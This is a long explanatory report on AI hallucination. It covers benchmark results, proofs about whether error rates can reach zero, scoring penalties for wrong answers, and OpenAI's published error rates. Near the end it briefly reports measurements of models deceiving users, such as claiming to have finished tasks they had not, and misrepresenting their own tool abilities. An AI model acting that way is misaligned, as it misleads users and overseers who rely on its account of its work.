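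The gain is smaller on harder material. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of tests from Google, includes one set of questions that models answer from memory and another for which they can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the share of right answers on each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and 83.8 percent with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. The two sets contain different questions, so the gaps don't measure the effect of search exactly. They suggest that search brings the models' scores closer together but still leaves at least 16 percent of questions without a correct answer. These are accuracy figures, so they don't separate Claude's errors from its abstentions.

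*HalluHard* (2026) offers a more direct comparison because it tested the same models with and without search. It uses difficult questions in multi-turn conversations, and its hallucination rates are much higher.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
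| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, mostly through large improvements on research and medical questions. But Claude's rate rose slightly on coding, as did GPT-5.2-thinking's on legal cases, and both models' average rates were still well above 20 percent. Newer models have probably improved on this, but the results suggest that answering trivia correctly is weak evidence that a product with search has solved the problem.

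### Obscure questions and everyday ones

A fair objection to these tests is that almost nobody asks such questions. SimpleQA Verified includes one about how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season. OpenAI chose the original questions because its models got them wrong, so an error rate of 44 percent doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 misleads its users. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether a model that does well on short answers will do well on long answers with many facts.

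Jackson and colleagues reply that AA-Omniscience covers professional knowledge, not trivia, in fields that account for 44 percent of US wages. They also argue that remembered knowledge matters even when a model can search, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* starts from questions that reflect what many users are interested in. But both tests then remove questions that models find easy. This undoes much of the benefit, because the remaining questions, even if they cover popular subjects, are no longer a fair sample of what people ask.

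A better defence is that hard questions can cause most of the errors even if they are rare. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions people ask are easy, and a model gets 1 percent of them wrong. The other five are as hard as SimpleQA's, and it gets 44 percent of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.95 + 2.2, or about 3.2 percent, and the five hard questions produce about 70 percent of the errors. If the model abstained on most of the hard questions and got only 5 percent of them wrong, the overall rate would fall to 1.2 percent. The size of that gain depends on the share of hard questions, which outsiders can only guess.

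## Can the rate reach zero? OpenAI's 2025 paper and the proofs around it

Emily Bender, the linguist who warned that the remaining errors would be the hard ones to notice, said in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* quotes her reason, a "mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* attributes a similar view to many machine-learning experts, who think models hallucinate because developers built them to respond to any prompt however they can.

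Bender's claim is partly about what people use models for, which no theorem can settle. The drug-dosage service described earlier breaks even at an error rate of 1 percent, so if a developer cut the rate from 20 percent to 2 percent, Bender would still be right about that use. Other researchers have tried to prove results about the error rate itself. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that a certain kind of model must make errors, but they also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. Both claims can be true because they concern models at different stages of training.

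### From judging text to writing it

The proof covers only base models, which are language models that have completed the first of two training stages. In this first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, and the resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text. In the second stage, post-training, they turn the base model into something like ChatGPT and often try to reduce hallucinations.

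"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe three base models that would make no errors. One always replies "I don't know", another copies out training documents at random, and the third matches the real distribution of language perfectly. The first two are useless as models of language, and the third would need far more training text than anyone could collect.

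The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Take all plausible texts and divide them into *V* valid ones and *E* erroneous ones. Then make a test in which half the items come from real language and the other half are erroneous texts picked at random. Any base model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/*E*, that counts as accepting the text as valid, and otherwise it counts as rejecting it. The share of items it misjudges limits how well it can write:

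error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

A model can make two kinds of mistakes on the test, and both lead to errors when it writes. It may accept erroneous texts. Each text it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so a model that accepts 10 percent of the erroneous texts must produce them more than 10 percent of the time. It may also reject valid texts. If the texts it rejects make up 10 percent of real language, a well-calibrated model will devote about 10 percent of its output to texts with low probabilities. The valid texts in that share can make up at most *V*/*E* of all output, since each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, and the rest of the share is erroneous. The bound has a factor of 2 because each kind of text makes up only half the test.

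The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real language that those texts make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If there were a gap, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would make the model fit the training text better, so training would tend to close it.

Suppose language consists only of statements of the form "X was born on this date", covering 1,000 people who come up equally often. The training text includes 800 of them, and the model has learned their birthdays perfectly. For the other 200, it can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. Each statement about an unfamiliar person gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cutoff of 1/364,000, so the model rejects all of them,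 including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10 percent. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 2 × 10 percent − 1/364, or 19.7 percent. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

The model that always replies "I don't know" can avoid errors despite the lower bound because it is very badly calibrated. If that phrase makes up 1 percent of real language but all of the model's output, δ is 0.99 and the bound falls below zero.

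### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows in advance how many facts a body of training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from obituaries of people whom nobody else mentions. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20 percent. (Half of the four people appear only once, but the rate counts statements.)

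If you remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it is about a person the other nine don't mention. The next statement collected therefore has roughly a 20 percent chance of being about someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate. In a calibrated base model's output, roughly the same share of statements will be about people whose birthdays were not in its training data, and nearly all those dates will be wrong.

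Ten statements are far too few to guarantee anything. In the full theorem, *N* is the number of training examples and *e* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If the singleton rate is 20 percent and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7 percent with a million training examples and at least 18 percent with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this bound can't be raised much, because some calibrated models have error rates no higher than about the singleton rate. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way.

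It also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text covers them. A base model would do much better than 20 percent on country capitals, which appear often in the text, and much worse on a test of obscure birthdays.

Besides missing facts, errors can come from a model being too simple to learn a pattern. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model the beginnings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow and must be wrong at least half the time. A better model gets both right. Counting letters seems to be a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, spells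 out the word and counts them reliably. Better models can eliminate errors like these, but they still can't work out an unrecorded birthday.

The theorem measures the rate per response and counts an abstention as valid. There is some doubt about which kind of hallucination these proofs cover. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines the framework of a 2024 forerunner by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as anything in the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Such a hallucination is closer to an unsupported statement than to a factual error. Kalai and colleagues argue that the 2025 bound holds for either meaning, because training text that is entirely true can't support a false statement.

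### Why finished products can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its output doesn't resemble human writing, so it isn't calibrated, and the bound doesn't apply to it.

The same reasoning complicates Raza Habib's forecast that developers could solve hallucinations within a year by preserving the calibration of base models. A model whose output matched the distribution of real language would still invent birthdays at about the singleton rate. To avoid this, it would have to use its confidence to decide when to abstain. That confidence could stay calibrated, but the output would not, because it would contain many more abstentions than ordinary text does.

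In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because nobody can answer some questions. The error rate could still reach zero, because a model can abstain on those questions. They add that this doesn't necessarily take a large model. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

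However, abstaining can leave out valid answers. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. The database and calculator are an extreme case of the second failure. None of these results shows that a generally useful assistant could reach an error rate of zero.

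### A penalty for wrong answers

If abstaining prevents errors, developers could presumably make their models do it more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. When wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

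They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *q*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*t*. Adding *qt* to both sides gives *q* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's probability of being right is higher than the target.

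| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 points | 25% |
| 0.8 | 4 points | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 10% |

With a target of 0.8, an answer with an 85 percent chance of being right gains an average of 0.25 points (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), while one with a 70 percent chance loses an average of half a point. The test can therefore include the 20 percent that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, and the model can take it into account before answering.

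A limit on the chance of error in each answer is much stricter than the same limit on the average. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, with a 1 percent chance of being wrong on 62 of them and no better than a coin toss on the other 38. If it answers everything, it gets about 19.6 percent wrong and passes an average threshold of 20 percent, but a user who asks one of the hard questions still gets a false answer half the time. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses four and an abstention scores zero, the model earns 58.9 points on the easy questions and loses 57 on the hard ones, for a total of 1.9. If it abstains on the hard questions, it scores 58.9, and its error rate on the questions it answers is 1 percent.

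Under the same penalty, a model scores above zero if fewer than 20 percent of its attempted answers are wrong, but it gets its highest score only by declining every question on which the risk of error is above 20 percent. A forecaster who adopts such a test has to specify whether success means meeting the limit on the average error rate or the limit on the risk for each question. Suleyman's reported definition, that the model "goofs 20% of the time", sounds like an average.

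A tester can measure a model's average error rate but not the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest asking the same questions at several confidence targets and comparing the results. If a model meets a target of 0.9, fewer than 10 percent of the answers it attempts should be wrong, and it should attempt more questions when the target is lower.

### Tests and replies in 2026

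In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question that states its own scoring rules an "open rubric". They point out that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of an elevator, and a model has no way to determine which standard applies unless the question states it.

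The researchers tested the effect of stating the scoring rules in SimpleQA's questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucinations, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. When the questions didn't state the rules, the remedy reduced errors for all four models but also reduced the share of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the rules, the models scored higher with the remedy at every penalty tried for a wrong answer (0, 1, 3 and 9 points). At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the remedy picked the better of the two answers instead.

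Without the remedy, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. With a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. Leading models from late 2025 were evidently too confident to follow an explicit confidence threshold on hard trivia.

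The authors ran this experiment themselves, with default settings and a remedy chosen for its simplicity, so it is better evidence about the scoring rule than about how the four models compare. It also doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models on such questions, which is the proposal's goal.

AA-Omniscience already uses a one-point penalty in its net score. Kalai and colleagues consider that better than no penalty, but they want the prompt to state the penalty. They also want established tests to change, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while they compete on accuracy elsewhere.

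The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* objected that the idea in the 2025 version wasn't new (*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Kalai and colleagues concede this about penalties for wrong answers, which some school exams have long used, but their argument for changing the main tests doesn't depend on novelty. A more serious objection is that OpenAI and its competitors choose what to optimise. They could penalise errors in their own training whatever the public tests reward, so the tests can explain only part of the problem.

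### Questions built to defeat every model

A different proof appears to rule out reaching zero even through post-training. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes. It treats the truth as another such function, which gives one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if it fails to match the truth on at least one question. The paper proves that for any list of models, however long, there is a truth function for which every model on the list hallucinates.

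The method, called diagonalisation, goes back to the 19th-century mathematician Georg Cantor. It involves listing the models and the questions, and choosing the correct answer to each question only after seeing the models' replies. The table shows this for three invented models.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | red | blue | red |
| Model 2 | blue | green | red |
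| Model 3 | blue | red | blue |
| Correct answer | blue | red | green |

The correct answer to question 1 only has to differ from model 1's reply. The answer to question 2 must differ from the replies of models 1 and 2, and the answer to question 3 from those of models 1, 2 and 3. If the table goes on forever, model 1 is wrong about every question, model 2 is wrong about every question from question 2 onwards, and so on, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training or a larger model doesn't help, because the resulting model is already in the table.

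The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Its correct answers are defined using the models' own outputs, whereas the facts about real birthdays and court cases don't depend on what a model says. Xu and colleagues also give some fixed tasks that exceed what current models can compute, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. For strings of 20 letters, the list has more than a million entries, and each further letter doubles its length. A model that attempted a long enough list would fail, but it could instead decline the task without stating anything false.

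Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to models that get information from outside, such as from a search engine or database. Many current chatbots do this. The proof also does not establish a rate, since a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong only once in a billion replies.

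Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this last point precise. They accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, but ask how often users would ask the questions a model gets wrong. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that gets every question after the tenth wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only 1 time in 1,024.

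Their theorem is that some training method can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is. The training examples must be correct, sufficiently numerous, and drawn from the same distribution as the users' questions. The method in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns nothing when a question is new. The proof counts a missing answer as a failure, so the result doesn't rely on abstaining.

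But the memoriser needs a huge amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^28 possible strings of up to 20 characters, and its training data must include nearly all those that users are likely to type. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with vastly less data unless it exploits some regularity in language. They don't claim that practical models need so much, since real language has plenty of regularities. They conclude only that hallucinations in practice come from a model's data or algorithm, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain them.

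This is compatible with the bound for base models. If correct data accumulates until every likely question has appeared many times, the singleton rate falls towards zero and the bound falls too, but nobody has such data for birthdays that appear in only one obituary.

### Which forecasts the proofs affect

The proofs matter most for forecasts that hallucinations will stop entirely. Marcus recalled Reid Hoffman predicting that they would "go away" in three months. If that means no question could produce one, the diagonal argument is a good reason to bet against it, at least for a model that works without outside information and attempts every question. The argument has no bearing on the forecast if it means that ordinary users would stop noticing hallucinations. Daniela Amodei's remark that there would always be "some rate" of error is a safe prediction when read strictly, but it would be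 true even if the rate were one in a billion.

Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated", and none of these proofs rules that out. Suppose a finished product behaved like a base model, and users asked about facts in the same proportions as its training text covered them. If 5 percent of the statements in that text gave facts found nowhere else in it, the lower bound on the product's hallucination rate would be only about 5 percent, a quarter of his reported threshold of 20 percent. The product could lower its rate further by searching or abstaining. Finding out whether companies got below 20 percent by 2025 requires measurement.

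A stricter relative threshold could fall below such a floor. Under the rules of one of the Manifold markets, a 95 percent reduction in hallucinations counts as a fix, which would mean going from a reference rate of 30 percent to 1.5 percent. If 2 percent of questions had no findable answer and the product guessed at all of them, it would miss that target even if it answered everything else correctly. It could still reach the target by declining about a quarter of those questions, provided the resolver didn't count an abstention as a failure.

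## OpenAI's error rates on ChatGPT questions

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for a sample of real ChatGPT requests. These rates reflect ordinary use more closely than rates from trivia tests or document summaries, but OpenAI chose the sample and built the grader itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes the sample as anonymised prompts representative of those users send to ChatGPT. The models could search the web. According to the GPT-5 system card, the report on testing and risks that OpenAI released with the model, a language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer, checked them, and marked errors as major or minor. The claim-level rate counts both kinds. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error.

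OpenAI also had people judge the extracted claims independently, and their verdicts matched the grader's 75 percent of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than the people did. That is plausible for a program that can look up every claim, but OpenAI was judging its own tool. The agreement rate alone is also weak evidence of the grader's accuracy. If one claim in ten is false, a grader that approved everything would match perfectly accurate raters 90 percent of the time. Agreement of 75 percent could mean that the grader missed errors or flagged correct claims, or that the raters were often wrong.

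| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

"With thinking" means the model reasons before it replies, as o3 does. If Suleyman's 20 percent threshold applies to answers, GPT-4o and o3 narrowly missed it, and GPT-5 met it easily both with and without thinking. If it applies to claims, all four models met it. The narrow misses may not mean much, because the launch post gives no sample size, and OpenAI would have needed about 17,000 answers to distinguish 20.6 percent from 20 with 95 percent confidence.

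The claim-level and answer-level error rates are easy to mix up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reports that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's, but it gives the answer-level rates, 11.6 percent for GPT-5 and 20.6 percent for GPT-4o, which amount to a 44 percent reduction. The 26 percent reduction is in the claim-level rates, 9.6 percent for GPT-5 and 12.9 percent for GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) repeated a calculation by the news site Mashable that GPT-5 would still hallucinate one time in ten on common tasks, which roughly fits either of GPT-5's rates.

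GPT-4o's response-level error rate was 4.3 times that of GPT-5 with thinking (20.6/4.8), and o3's was 4.6 times as high (22/4.8). Both fall short of the fivefold improvement in the Metaculus question, and neither older model is GPT-4 as released. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives only GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on different tests, so it can't supply a comparable rate for GPT-4. For the improvement to be fivefold, GPT-4 would have needed a major error in at least 24 percent of its answers, which is plausible for an older model that could not search the web when it came out.

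The 4.8 percent rate also applies only to the reasoning model, which wrote only some of the answers ChatGPT users received. In GPT-5, a router (a program that assigns each request to a model) chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions take over when users reach their limits. If the router sent one request in five to the reasoning model, and each model's error rate held for the requests it received, 0.8 × 11.6 + 0.2 × 4.8, or 10.2 percent, of answers would have contained a major error, about half GPT-4o's rate.

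### From claims to answers

If 1 percent of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one error. Conversely, if a fraction *r* of answers contain an error and each answer has *n* claims, the claim-level error rate is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*). A threshold of 20 percent of answers is therefore equivalent to 1.1 percent of claims if answers have 20 claims, and 4.4 percent if they have five.

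This conversion fails when errors cluster. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are false. If the errors were independent, about 18 answers would contain at least one. If each affected answer had four false claims, only five answers would be affected, and if all the false claims were in the same answer, only one would be. A claim-level error rate of 1 percent is therefore compatible with any response-level rate from 1 to 20 percent.

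A model can produce such a group when it confuses two people with the same name and then describes the wrong one's career. Differences between subjects have a similar effect. Suppose nine tenths of a model's answers are on easy subjects, where it gets 0.1 percent of claims wrong, and the rest are on hard subjects, where it gets 9.1 percent wrong. The average is still 1 percent, but only about 10 percent of answers contain an error, and most of those are on the hard subjects.

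OpenAI reported that 12.9 percent of GPT-4o's claims were wrong and that 20.6 percent of its answers contained a major error. If errors were independent, that claim-level rate would put at least one error in about half of all five-claim answers. Part of the gap must come from the answer-level rate leaving out minor errors, and some of the rest probably comes from errors clustering in the same answers. The published rates don't show how much each contributes.

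The size of an improvement can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with thinking on two public sets of prompts, LongFact, which asks for detailed explanations, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists GPT-5's hallucination rates as 0.7 percent on LongFact's questions about concepts and 1.0 percent on FActScore, compared with 4.5 and 5.7 percent for o3. On the LongFact questions, that is a 6.4-fold reduction in errors per claim. If every answer made 20 claims and errors were independent, 13 percent of GPT-5's answers and 60 percent of o3's would contain an error, a 4.6-fold reduction. With 100 claims per answer, the rates would be about 50 and 99 percent, a twofold reduction. A forecast of at least a fivefold reduction from o3 would therefore be correct if errors were counted per claim, but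 not if they were counted per answer at either length.

### Correcting for the grader

A resolver who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can estimate the real error rate from the measured one. If the grader catches a share *s* of the answers that contain errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

real rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a grader catches 75 percent of the bad answers and flags 5 percent of the sound ones, a measured error rate of 10 percent implies a real rate of 5/70, or about 7 percent. A measured rate of 5 percent is compatible with no errors, because false alarms alone would produce it. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's response-level figures, using three hypothetical graders that each catch 75 percent of the bad answers.

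| Model | Measured rate | Real rate if the grader flags 5% of sound answers | Real rate if it flags 1% | Real rate if it flags none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 22.3% | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| o3 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 11.6% | 9.4% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.8% | 0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

With all three graders, the older models' error rates are above 20 percent and GPT-5's is below it. Whether GPT-5 improved fivefold depends much more on the grader. The share of errors caught cancels out when the resolver divides one corrected rate by another, so the ratio of GPT-4o's rate to that of GPT-5 with thinking is (20.6 − *f*)/(4.8 − *f*), where *f* is the percentage of sound answers wrongly flagged. This ratio reaches five when *f* is about 0.85 percent. If the grader wrongly flagged even one sound answer in 100, GPT-5 with thinking had less than a fifth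 of GPT-4o's error rate.

That assumes the grader catches both models' errors equally well. Emily Bender's warning about errors that are harder to notice could apply to graders as well as readers. Suppose the grader caught 75 percent of GPT-4o's bad answers but only half of those from GPT-5 with thinking, and raised no false alarms. The real error rates would then be 27.5 and 9.6 percent, a 2.9-fold improvement.

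OpenAI's 75 percent agreement figure doesn't settle this because it measures agreement on individual claims, not the share of bad answers that the grader catches. To estimate *s* and *f*, experts would have to check random samples of both the answers the grader passed and those it flagged, preferably for each model separately.

### The same model, measured again

OpenAI published more error rates when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AIgazine reports them alongside new figures for two earlier models. The first row repeats the August result for comparison.

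| Model and test | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 with thinking, figures published with GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with thinking, same source | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, same source | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The claim-level rate for GPT-5 with thinking fell by three quarters between the two tests, while the response-level rate rose by half. A change in the model could hardly have caused both, so OpenAI most likely changed the prompts, the grader or the way it split answers into claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare safety test scores across system cards, because the graders and data sets change.

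On the later test, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 5.8 percent and GPT-5 had 7.3, an improvement by a factor of about 1.26. Ignoring the warning and comparing GPT-5.2's 5.8 percent with GPT-5's earlier 4.8 would wrongly suggest that reliability had fallen. Whether the improvement since GPT-4o reaches the fivefold threshold again depends on the method. Dividing GPT-4o's original 20.6 percent by 5.8 gives a 3.6-fold improvement. Multiplying the two improvements that OpenAI measured on matching tests, 4.3 from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with thinking and 1.26 from GPT-5 with thinking to GPT-5.2, gives 5.4. The second method is sounder because it never compares rates from different tests, but it assumes that a ratio found on one set of prompts would hold on another.

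GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer version is not always the more accurate one.

### The default model of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model produced 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in conversations users had flagged for factual errors. These are reductions by factors of 2.1 and 1.6. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so we can't tell from it whether either model meets a threshold of 20 percent.

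OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes these two sets of prompts and a third, which represents ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. A grader with web access again measures the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one error. OpenAI states that the values "do not reflect production prevalence", because it chose the prompts to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. A forecaster therefore can't treat these values as an update of the August 2025 rates, even though both come from real conversations.

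Conversations that users have flagged are especially likely to favor a new model. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. If they are tested only on questions that the first model always gets wrong, the second will make a tenth as many errors, although the two are equally reliable overall. The flagged conversations came from users of OpenAI's earlier models, so some of the 37.3 percent may be due to this selection. The high-stakes set is less exposed to the problem, since OpenAI describes it by subject and difficulty and doesn't mention past failures.

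"Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous. If an old answer makes 20 claims with two errors and a new one makes ten claims with one error, the number of false claims has halved, but the share of claims that are false is unchanged. OpenAI advertises the new model's answers as tighter, so this could have happened. However, on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters and its predecessor's 1,724, so shorter answers probably don't explain the improvement on medical prompts.

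### Two hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, released in September 2026, has a much lower published rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 4.2 percent for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2 percent for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate".

The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own abilities, rather than how often it gets facts about the world wrong. OpenAI lists it under alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination" test on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities and what its tools allow it to do. Dividing 12.2 by 4.2 gives 2.9, so the benchmark and this test are almost certainly the same. A model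 would fail it by promising to send an email when it has no access to an email account, but not by giving the wrong date for a treaty.

Such errors are still hallucinations under the broad definition, and they can do damage when people delegate work. OpenAI had measured a related fault in 2025. In a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT use, it found deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model had not finished, in 4.8 percent of o3's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's when reasoning. (By coincidence, 4.8 percent is also the share of answers in which GPT-5 with thinking made a major factual error.)

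Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra's hallucination rate at 51 percent in the same month, down from 92 percent for Sol. The rate is based on AA-Omniscience's hard questions and excludes those the model got right. Astra's accuracy also rose by four points, so its lower rate didn't come from withholding right answers. Astra meets a 20 percent threshold on OpenAI's figure but not on Artificial Analysis's. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra misinforms people who ask everyday questions, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't include one.

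Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published an error rate for a representative sample of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's result for Claude Mythos Preview and Google's FACTS scores both come from questions chosen to be difficult, so any gap between them and OpenAI's 4.8 percent would mostly reflect how hard the questions were.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the conversations private, since people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and legal troubles. But without access to the conversations, outsiders can't repeat the test on the same prompts, judge whether the sample was representative, or tell whether they would agree with OpenAI on which errors are major and which are minor.

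The make-up of the sample could affect the error rate as much as the grading does. People often ask ChatGPT to rewrite an email or suggest a name for a cat, and the answers may contain no factual claims. Suppose four in ten sampled answers contained none and OpenAI included them in the total. GPT-5's error rate without thinking would then be 19.3 percent (11.6/0.6) of the answers that could contain a factual error, almost exactly Suleyman's threshold. If OpenAI had already removed such requests, the rate would stay at 11.6 percent. Its launch post describes the prompts only as representative of production traffic, which would normally include such requests.

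Outsiders can run new models on LongFact and FActScore, whose prompts are public, or collect requests from volunteers. They have less time to check a comparison with an older model, because OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.3 Instant available to paying users for only three months after replacing it. Anyone testing the 52.5 percent claim in ChatGPT therefore had until about August 2026. Fortune and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) both attribute the claims of improvement to OpenAI and describe no tests of their own.

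OpenAI has an interest in reporting low error rates, but it has also published unflattering results. It reported that o3 made major errors in slightly more answers than GPT-4o did, and that GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5. It probably would not have published these if it were inventing its results. Selective reporting is more likely, because OpenAI can decide after seeing the results which set of prompts to include in an announcement and whether to give a rate or only a percentage reduction.

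## Journalists' audits of AI answers about the news

Journalists can test a company's chatbot without access to its private chat logs by asking it their own questions about the news and checking the replies. NewsGuard has done this regularly since 2024. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had predicted in his Nieman Lab article that 2024 would be the year models would "begin to stop" making things up.

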